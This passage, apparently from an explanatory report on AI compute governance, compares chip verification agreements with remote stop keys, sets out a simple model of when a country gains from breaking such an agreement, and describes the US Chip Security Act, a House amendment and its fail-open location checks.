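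Countries could also do without a stop key. Under a verification agreement, chips would only produce proof of how their owners had used them, and governments would decide how to respond to violations. A chip whose key was lost could no longer prove what it had done, but it would keep working. However, nobody could use the system to stop a dangerous training run immediately.

*International Security Applications* judges that such an agreement would probably be more stable, because each side could respond immediately if the other broke it. In its simple model, breaking the agreement is worthwhile if *W* × (1 − *D*) × *P* is greater than 1. *W* is the value of winning an AI race compared with keeping the agreement, *D* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and *P* is the chance that the first side to break the agreement wins. If *D* is 10%, *P* has to exceed about 74% when *W* is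 1.5, and about 56% when *W* is 2. The result therefore depends heavily on how much governments value winning, which nobody can measure.

Any of these arrangements would cover only some of the world's chips at first. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that older chips would stay in use for years with few or no built-in guarantees. Their continued use weakens a shared veto, but it would also leave some computers running if the authorisers lost their keys.

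### What Congress is considering

American legislation is much more modest. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. It would also have the government study further measures, including ways to change how illegally acquired chips function. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* interprets such changes as including a kill switch, and objects that mandatory mechanisms could introduce new weaknesses.

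A House committee approved its version by 42 votes to none, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). In June 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga proposed adding a revised text to another bill. That text, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), does not direct the Commerce Department to require a kill switch or a mechanism that disables a chip outside a permitted area. It does not prohibit the department from requiring them either, since it leaves the department's other enforcement powers unchanged. The requirements would not apply to chips in the United States.

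Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported that the Senate was still considering the Chip Security Act for its annual defence bill in November. The Semiconductor Industry Association had called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who supports the act, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that the company, an association member, could meet them. Foster's account concerns tracking, so it is not evidence that Nvidia could easily build a licence check into thousands of places on a chip.

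Huizenga's text would make the location check fail-open, meaning that a chip would keep working even if it could not confirm its location. The company might then have to tell the Commerce Department, after a reasonable time to investigate or make repairs. A chip that signs its replies to a location check still needs a private key, but losing that key would lead to a report or an inspection instead of a shutdown. This is a sensible way to begin, because regulators could learn how often such keys fail before anyone makes a chip's operation depend on them.
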